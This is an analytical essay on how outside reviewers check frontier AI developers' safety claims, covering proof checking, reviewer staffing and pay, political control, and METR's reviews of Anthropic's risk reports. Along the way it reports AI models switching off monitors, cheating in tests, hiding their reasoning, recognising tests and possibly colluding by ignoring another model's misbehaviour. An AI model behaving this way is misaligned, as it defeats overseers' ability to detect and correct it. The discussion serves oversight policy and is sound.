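Review could be much easier if claims came with proofs that anyone could verify, as they can in mathematics. An internal version of Claude found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic privately shared the results with several cryptographers on November 16, 2026. When it published them two weeks later, the cryptographers had the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) ready. They concluded that breaking the current American standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, and they advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption.

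Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic had supplied its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That probably helped the group work quickly, since its members could focus on what the theorems meant for real encryption. The group doesn't credit Lean with its speed, though, and it also benefited from its members' expertise in the subject and from AI models that helped estimate the resources the attack would need.

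A computer check establishes that a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For the lattice results, Anthropic had AI models compare the formal statements with the papers.

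Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even a verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. Anthropic's theorem describes how the resources an attack needs grow as one measure of the lattice's size becomes extremely large, but the two standards the group examined fix that measure at 256, so cryptographers had to work out what the theorem implied at that size. Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, could say within a day that no practical attack existed, but expected the consequences for the standards to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days".

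A computer usually can't check any part of a safety claim. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model will not undermine its safeguards" that covers everything the model might do, so a program has nothing to verify. Reviewers have to judge whether the tests resemble real use, whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests, and whether the developer overlooked a route to disaster.

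Objections can be easier to check than clearances. If a reviewer produces a record of the model switching off a monitor, other people can examine the record and perhaps reproduce the behaviour. Anyone can likewise look up what happened in the CrowdStrike example and decide whether it contradicts Google DeepMind's assumption. This helps the case for letting less knowledgeable reviewers overrule developers, since a reviewer can have solid grounds to object even when nobody has enough evidence to clear the model.

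But the reviewer must have something to examine. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that other cryptographic weaknesses found by their unreleased models posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The companies had not published that research, so the public could not check this claim the way it could check the lattice proofs.

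### Telling a weak argument from a strong one

The burden of proof reduces what a reviewer needs to know, but the reviewer still has to recognise a bad argument. If a reviewer in the invented example objected to half of all releases regardless of whether they were safe, a release would have a 10% chance of being dangerous whether the reviewer objected to it or cleared it, the same as with no reviewer. The objections would cause the company many delays without making the public safer.

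A reviewer who can't judge quality may go by appearance instead, and AI makes that riskier. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood their system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that documents written by AI can look coherent when nobody responsible for them has that understanding. The paper proposes testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances, and revise the conclusion when challenged. It presents tests of this kind but reports no trials of them. A reviewer could put similar questions to a developer's executives, but would need to know enough to recognise a poor answer.

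AI can also write objections, which might help a small review team. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial safety arguments, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Human reviewers scored each part of an objection as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable, and the study tries to automate that scoring. Without such a filter, a reviewer could overwhelm a developer with generic objections that would apply equally well to any model.

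Even a skilled reviewer might block everything. Barrett and Bloomfield's team applied the standards of older safety-critical industries to Google DeepMind's case, and thought that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field. If so, a reviewer who insisted on those standards would presumably reject every frontier model, and the result would depend entirely on where the burden of proof lay. With the invented numbers, stopping every release would be right if a wrongful release did more than 20 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. Someone who expects the worst case to be a global catastrophe might well accept that, but a developer that expects at worst a bad week and an emergency update would not. Skill in reviewing safety cases would not settle that disagreement.

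A developer can resolve some objections. Google DeepMind could define severe harm, describe the tools its model has, and list who will use it. Merrell, too, could have run better studies. A reviewer who asks for proof that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to satisfy, because neither side can yet describe a study that would provide such proof.

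## Whether reviewers can hire and keep enough experts

Most reviewers of frontier AI have more staff than Frances Kelsey's office, which had eleven people to review every new American drug. But they have to follow several developers at once, and they recruit from the same small group of researchers and engineers as those developers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills auditors need, calls the AI universe "a very small one" in an interview for *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026).

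New laws could give reviewers much more work. A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in November 2026, would require an annual audit of each large developer's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask", though she didn't think the challenge was insurmountable.

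METR's recent work at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of the staff this would take. Its assessment of AI research there took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of one person's time. If the law covered five developers, it would require 15 risk evaluations a year. At 27.5 weeks each, they would take about 412 weeks of work, or nine full-time people. But METR studied only one subject. If each evaluation covered four subjects of that size, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and internal security, the evaluations would take 36 people, not counting staff for the compliance audits.

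### Staff, budgets and pay

METR had 35 employees in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. METR's March 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. On its careers page, METR calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

That seems fair on salaries. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus equity. METR's highest advertised salary is only about 9% lower. But METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to give its staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An OpenAI employee with a $500,000 salary and an average stock award would make four times as much as a METR employee on the same salary. A few very large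 awards can inflate an average, and shares can lose value, but equity still accounts for most of the pay difference at the top.

Government reviewers pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in June 2026. AISI's job advertisement *Research Director* (2025) listed usual pay for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000, though the institute would consider paying a director more. The top of that range was worth about $195,000 at the time, roughly two-thirds of the lowest salary in METR's advertisement.

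The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other matters, such as helping European industry adopt AI. The Commission also sought 60 outside experts that year for a scientific panel to advise the office.

The American centre, CAISI, has the smallest budget of the government reviewers. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

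| Body | People | Money | Advertised pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 (August 2026) | Mostly donations | $285,548–$503,116 (March 2026) | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | £66 million a year (June 2026) | £105,000–£145,000 for senior technical staff (August 2025) | None |
| CAISSI | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press (November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Federal pay, with ceilings | None |
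| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025), plus places for 60 outside experts | Part of the Commission's budget | EU staff scales | None |
| Frontier developers | Hundreds of safety and security researchers between them (2025) | Billions of dollars each | $555,000 for OpenAI's head of preparedness (December 2025) | About $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI, on average (2025) |

### Whether higher pay would solve the shortage

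Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that the biggest obstacle to AI safety research is a lack of people, not money. According to 金融界's account of the interview, METR can raise the funds it needs and would ideally be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. He would like the field to have ten times as many people.

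An employer that can't find staff may not be offering enough, and METR hasn't tested what would happen if it matched the developers' total pay. Giving each of its 35 employees another $1.5 million a year would cost $52.5 million. AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. So Barnes's statement probably means that METR can raise enough to pay good salaries, but it doesn't show that METR could raise enough to compete with the developers' equity.

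Even if METR could, many of the people it attracted might come from other reviewers or from university research on the same problems. Higher pay enlarges the field only if it draws people away from the developers or persuades newcomers to train for the work. People who leave developers may still be loyal to them, and newcomers take years to train.

The British institute is further evidence that salary isn't decisive. It pays far less than METR but has about three times as many technical staff as METR has employees. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pay, because London salaries are generally lower than those around San Francisco and the institute has had government funding since 2023. But the institute also offers things that some researchers value, including access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and direct influence on government.

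Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks such influence might help his organisation too. He told Business Insider that more people might leave AI companies for METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even without equity, and that the field could then grow very quickly. He has an interest in such regulation, since METR could become an official auditor. Still, it's plausible that an engineer would accept a large pay cut more readily for work a company had to heed than for advice it could ignore.

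Pay may matter more for keeping people than for attracting them. Britain's AISI listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page listed him as the former chief scientist. The page listed no technical vacancies. AISI may have filled every post, or it may have been unable to afford more. Either way, raising salaries within a fixed budget would have left it with fewer people.

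Better pay could help government reviewers compete for and keep experienced staff. It would do much less to increase the number of people in the field over the next year or two, when the first audit laws take effect.

### The American centre's missing director and missing reports

CAISSI has had trouble with turnover as well as pay. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as its acting director. ABC News reports that other staff have left too.

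Estimates of its budget vary. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a presentation from June, puts it at $11 million and describes a request for $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and calls it too small for the tasks the government has assigned. At AVERI's planned cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 21 people and $28 million for about 60. Federal salaries are lower than that, but a testing centre also has to pay for computing and security.

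The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is a little surprising for a company the centre tests. A developer might sincerely want a competent government tester, and might also prefer one national reviewer to different auditors in every state.

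The halt seems to have been partial. NIST lists draft guidance from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, open for public comment until February 2027. It also lists advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. These publications are useful, but guidance on testing doesn't give the public the centre's results from testing an American model.

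Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved with the centre. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said the centre's leaders had to be moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

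The Associated Press said in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Two former government officials described the request, speaking anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics feared that the administration might politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

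### Political control and capture by firms

Critics fear both capture by a firm and political control, which call for different remedies. Political control means that officials decide what a reviewer may examine or conclude. For example, the White House would be exercising political control if it held back a damaging report to make American models look better than Chinese ones, even if no company had asked for the delay and every tester at the centre had objected.

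Political control and capture can overlap. A developer that persuaded the White House to hold back the report would get the benefit of a captured reviewer without influencing any testers. This is closer to what Stigler described than a free supply of tokens is, because the firm would get a favour that only the state can grant. But political control can also hurt a developer, since an administration quarrelling with a company could press for a harsher finding than the evidence supported.

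Rules against capture don't help much here, because a tester who owns no shares in the developer, has no friends there and promises never to work there can still have a boss who won't publish the test. Better protections would be a director whom the president can't easily fire, a legal duty to publish results by a fixed date, and a right for staff to record their disagreement. The House bill to give the centre a legal basis could include these protections, though a legal basis alone wouldn't guarantee them.

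Elected officials can reasonably set the centre's priorities, such as spending more time on cyberattacks than on chatbots that flatter their users, but they shouldn't decide whether a model succeeded in an attack. When the centre publishes its methods and results, outsiders have some chance of noticing such interference. When it publishes nothing about a model, they can't tell whether officials suppressed a finding, the staff were too busy to write it up, or the information was too sensitive to release.

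The turmoil may also worsen the shortage. A researcher considering a lower salary in exchange for public influence will presumably hesitate to join a centre that lost two directors in one year and might not publish the research.

### Borrowing experts

Governments have tried to work around their own pay rules. Britain placed its research director job outside the civil service's standard pay scheme for digital and technical staff. AISI also adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary for technical jobs and contributes 28.97% of that salary to a pension. This lets the institute pay more than an ordinary department, but still far less than a developer's total pay.

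Reviewers can also use secondments, in which an expert joins the reviewer temporarily and then returns to their old employer. The British institute says it may support secondments, and it wanted a research director who would stay at least a year. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* likewise invited experts to become guest researchers or federal employees. A secondment can bring in recent knowledge cheaply, but its value for reviewing a developer depends heavily on which employer the expert will return to.

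American law limits the supply. LawAI examined how the government could bring in AI security experts during an emergency and found three promising legal routes, each with a serious drawback:

- An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost with the expert's employer, but excludes for-profit companies, including every frontier developer.
- An expert or consultant appointment can bring in someone from a company, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do.
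- A Schedule A appointment, which skips some ordinary hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but no cost-sharing.

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret security clearance usually adds several months, and clearance for the most sensitive material can take over a year. Only citizens can get these clearances, which rules out many AI experts living in the United States. Past drug use can also disqualify or discourage applicants, which LawAI considers especially relevant to Silicon Valley.

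Equity makes private jobs attractive and also harder to leave temporarily. Federal conflict rules may require an expert to sell shares or stay out of decisions that affect their value. Someone planning to serve for four months might reasonably refuse to give up stock worth several years' salary. Dropping these rules for short appointments would attract more people, but it would also let them judge companies in which they have a large financial stake.

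LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who would get their clearances in advance, train together and serve briefly in a crisis. That would remove much of the delay. But LawAI warns that employers may resist lending people during a crisis, when they are most valuable. If several developers had similar break-ins in the same week, their security engineers would be busy at work when the government wanted them. A reserve also suits rare emergencies better than routine reviews, which benefit from people who remember earlier ones.

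The EU's panel instead draws on people who mostly keep their other jobs. Under the AI Act, members must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider. They can formally alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk from a model, advise on how to test models, and help evaluate a model if the Commission appoints them. If all 60 members gave one day a week, they would supply as much labour as 12 full-time employees and cover far more specialities than a team of 12 could.

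The independence rule bars employees of rival developers, including some of the people who know most about training frontier models. Cotra suspects that the best-qualified outsiders work at these companies. The panel could still hear from them without giving them a vote, as American cardiology panels do, but it would need members who could tell when a rival was exaggerating.

### Using AI models as extra staff

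Reviewers could also hand some of their work to AI. Reading thousands of records of what a model did is slow and repetitive, and an AI model can do much of it in an afternoon. Suppose a developer provides 10,000 records, 20 of which show a model breaking its rules, and an AI assistant flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The human reviewers would then read about 218 records, including 18 of the violations. They would miss two violations but avoid nearly 98% of the reading.

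AI models do worse when the task calls for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR gave models a range of such tasks, including designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored the resulting evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reviewing a safety case is a different task, but it also requires judging, without an answer key, whether a conclusion follows.

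These results suggest that AI can help a reviewer carry out a test that an expert has designed, but is much less able to replace the expert. That may change soon, since the same study found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. The results also suggest that reviewers' work is growing, because METR's new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Measuring a two-week task directly means paying a skilled person for two weeks, perhaps several times over.

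The most capable assistant is often the developer's own model, and a reviewer who uses it depends on the developer for more than free tokens. The developer could withdraw the model, change it halfway through a review, or in principle see the reviewer's questions. The model might also share the blind spots of the system it is checking, since the same company trained both, perhaps on much of the same data. At worst, the model could undermine oversight by deliberately ignoring another model's misbehaviour.

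A reviewer can test for some of this by planting, say, 50 known violations among the records and counting how many the assistant finds. If it finds 45, the reviewer can reasonably estimate that it misses about one in ten violations of that kind. But people would have to invent the violations, and the assistant might be worse at spotting real ones, especially if another AI had tried to hide them. Running a rival company's model over the same records would help, as would having people read a random sample of the records that neither model flagged. Using an open-weight model on the reviewer's own computers would remove the developer's control over the assistant, but that model might be less capable.

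These checks let the reviewer gain capacity even from the developer's own model, because a violation the model misses has several other chances of being found. A reviewer that skips them hands part of its judgement back to the company it is reviewing. Some of the saved labour therefore has to go into checking the assistant, which takes people who can recognise a violation.

### What a small team can do and what needs numbers

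A small team does best when one good discovery is enough. A single METR employee found the holes in Anthropic's monitoring, and the six part-time reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent less than four person-months on it in total. Ten times as many people would not have done either task ten times better. One decisive objection is enough to defeat a weak argument, and an experienced reviewer may find it sooner than a large team would.

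Confirming that nothing is wrong takes far more labour. Reviewers have to search many training runs, repeat tests and keep watching after each change. METR has assigned six of its 35 employees to Anthropic. Teams of that size at four developers would take up 24 people, leaving 11 to run the organisation, investigate incidents and do all its other research. Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help, according to 金融界, and a reviewer that small has to choose which work to take on. In a March job advertisement, METR described its research on measuring capabilities as "currently paused". It gave no reason, and it was publishing such measurements again by November.

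Having more experts also helps a reviewer stay independent. An organisation with only three biosecurity specialists can hardly take one off a review, even if she used to share a flat with someone at the developer.

Not all these people need to be rare experts. Ordinary auditors and security analysts could check dates and access logs, which would free METR's researchers to investigate the questions that few others understand. Training more auditors and analysts would also be easier than finding another 35 people who could work at METR.

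Private organisations will need time to build up their staff, and the laws may pass first. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, two members of Congress, are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the verification in the meantime, Jacobs told Irwin. CAISI is the obvious body to do this work, but it would need a permanent director and much more than $10 million a year.

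## How much reviewers can check when the developer supplies the evidence

Even with a permanent director and a much bigger budget, the American testing centre would have to ask developers for most of what it examines. An unreleased model and the records of its training and testing exist only on the developer's computers. Every outside reviewer has this problem, however many experts it employs, and a developer can give any of them a false impression without lying.

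### What a reviewer gets from the developer

| What the developer supplies | How it can mislead without a lie |
|---|---|
| The model | The reviewer tests one version while the company's staff use another with better tools |
| Computing power | The reviewer can afford too few attempts to see rare behaviour or the model's full ability |
| Internal test results | The company hands over the results it considers relevant, or the best of several runs |
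| Answers to questions | The answer is literally correct, or the person giving it hasn't checked |
| Interviews | The employees who volunteer are those most comfortable with the company's position |
| Permission to publish | Readers see the conclusion but only the weaker part of the evidence |

Some of these effects can be large. If a model sabotages its task once in every 1,000 attempts, a reviewer with enough computing power for 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. If a model passes a safety test only 20% of the time, a team that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, which it could give the reviewer as a genuine result. This can happen unintentionally. An engineer might rerun a failed test because the first attempt seemed to hit a bug, but never think of rerunning one that the model had passed.

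METR tries to limit the problem with an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that it asks the developer to confirm. One is that nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another is that METR's access is good enough to draw out roughly the best performance the company has seen. METR also asks the company to confirm that it knows of nothing else a researcher would consider essential. OpenAI completed a checklist for GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A company can still lie on the checklist, but it would have to lie to hide some things it could otherwise have left out, and employees are presumably more reluctant to lie than to omit something.

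An agreed list of questions can also limit an investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI had to keep to seven questions the two sides had settled beforehand.

### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much extra resources help an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internal workings the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor's own network was, which they treat as a measure of computing power. They knew the right answers, so they could score every combination.

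In one task, the auditor estimated how much a model's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger network improved the estimate more than seeing inside the model did. That makes sense, since an average over 100 queries has about a fifth of the random error of an average over four.

In another task, closer to the worry about developers, the auditor sent the model a query and had to work out whether the developer had passed on the real response or the model's response to some other input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most. Those layers are nearest to the input, so they presumably keep the clearest traces of the query the model actually received.

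The last task was to spot lies by four openly available language models. Access to one internal layer instead of none helped most, while more queries and a larger network helped modestly. For kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, but a larger network still did.

The results suggest that reviewers and developers have some room to bargain. A developer that refuses to give deeper access to its model could reasonably offer more queries instead if the question is about average behaviour, but not if the question is whether the developer's own answers are genuine, where more queries would be a poor substitute. But Goyal and colleagues built the small models used in two of the three tasks, and they varied only what the auditor could see of the model. They note that others could extend the method to documents and logs, which have mattered at least as much as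 model access in METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assess the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They present the report as practice for obligations the company might face later, and conclude that the risk from its models was very low but not negligible.

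METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. METR saw the report without redactions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model was below a danger threshold. Anthropic also completed the checklist. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the checklist.

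METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the new model than into its predecessor, though Anthropic's argument relied partly on them. METR also had only the company's word that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

Anthropic indicated on the checklist that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach the model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

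The correction shows that follow-up questions are useful, but METR could not have made the correction alone. It didn't have the training records, so it depended on Anthropic to search them properly and admit what the search found. A company that preferred its first answer could have searched less thoroughly.

The same issue led to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, which had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue bad aims or recognise a test by something like instinct, without writing this down. It still thought this was unlikely to create a significant risk, given the model's limited abilities.

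An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, although some on the final list were new. The process worked because Anthropic cooperated. METR has said its pilot practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

### The Opus 4.6 report

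The next review was faster. Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. METR saw the five passages Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of the internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR weakened or dropped several of its objections because of Anthropic's answers. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had reviewed those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Both the explanation and the downgrade were reasonable, but METR relied on Anthropic's description of the check.

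In another private answer, Anthropic said that one of its tests of whether the model could misbehave unnoticed had problems with its method, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

METR also objected to how Anthropic described a staff survey. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR wrote that Anthropic's phrasing "somewhat overstates the results", and that the follow-up might have pressured them.

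The five may also have misread the question. Either way, "0 of 16" was accurate, but a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't guess that nearly a third of the participants had first said the opposite. METR found the original answers in another document Anthropic had published, so careful reading mattered more here than special access.

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its own tests, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it warned that it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Neither the evidence from public use nor the test results depended on Anthropic's account. But a reviewer helping to decide whether to release a model would not yet have evidence from public use.

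Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but the only change it got was a vaguer description of how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the first, which shows the report as METR originally received it.

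### From the February report to the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, dated February 2026, covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that this part of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably.

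The report also relied on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and signs of acceleration that the company was monitoring. In its updated review, METR (2026) noted that there were no specific redactions to comment on, because Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than including it. METR had seen some of the evidence through other work with the company, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

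The August report, which covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, was more forthcoming. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

METR reviewed two sections of the risk report. It saw only the report itself for its October review of the section on misalignment, but it had a private version and a large amount of internal data for its November review of the section on AI research. Only the November review questioned whether the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

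### The case of 1.97

The public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making it significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

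METR used the figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a difference far too small to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement accurately described what Anthropic believed, and it was arguably fair, since the company thought its estimate was probably too high. Anthropic also said publicly that it had become less confident, explaining that the most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer captured further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). But "not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.3 and 1.97, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from those figures about how soon AI might dramatically accelerate Anthropic's work.

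Asking directly whether AI had doubled the speed of research might not have helped, because an Anthropic employee could have honestly answered "not yet". A reviewer would have needed to ask for the estimate or, better, for the document containing it and the figures behind it. METR had the document, but the public learned of the 1.97 estimate only in November, twelve weeks after the August statement.

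### The November assessment

METR's staff arrived at Anthropic two days before the company published the August report and stayed until October 29. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The material included scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. But according to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded.

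METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rested partly on an index that combines results from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but that accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Its team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

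The estimate also depended on which models were included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, Bot Mutiny reports. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less finely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz notes that with only Anthropic's public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, and nobody outside Anthropic could have included them without its help.

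METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without that extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). November's "twice as fast" is therefore not the same measure as August's "factor of 2", which compared research with and without AI. The calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

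In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence of the size of AI's contribution. An engineer may write code 12 times faster and still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The published assessment is about 100 pages long, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

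Redactions had mattered far less in METR's earlier work. In the 2025 pilot, METR found them small and justified. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what it had left out, mainly details of the checklist and some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. The change is probably due in large part to the subject, since competitors have much more use for evidence of how a company speeds up its research than for evidence that a model won't sabotage its developer.

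Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The second reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic also had a financial interest in keeping secrets from its rivals. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the biggest such sale ever. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

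Evidence can also be checked without being published. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress would need experts to help interpret the report, but those experts could at least see whether they agreed with METR.

### When silence counts against a developer

Reviewers can sometimes learn from what a developer leaves out. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but can't fake the proof. They showed that a sceptical buyer can get the seller to reveal almost everything.

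Suppose each developer has a safety score from 1 to 10, all equally common, and can show it to a reviewer or keep quiet:

1. A developer with a 10 shows it.
2. The reviewer now assumes that a silent developer has between 1 and 9, or 5 on average.
3. Developers with 6 to 9 don't want the reviewer to think they have a 5, so they show their scores too.
4. Silence now suggests a score between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so developers with a 4 or 5 speak up.
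5. This continues until only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their score, and silence gives them away.

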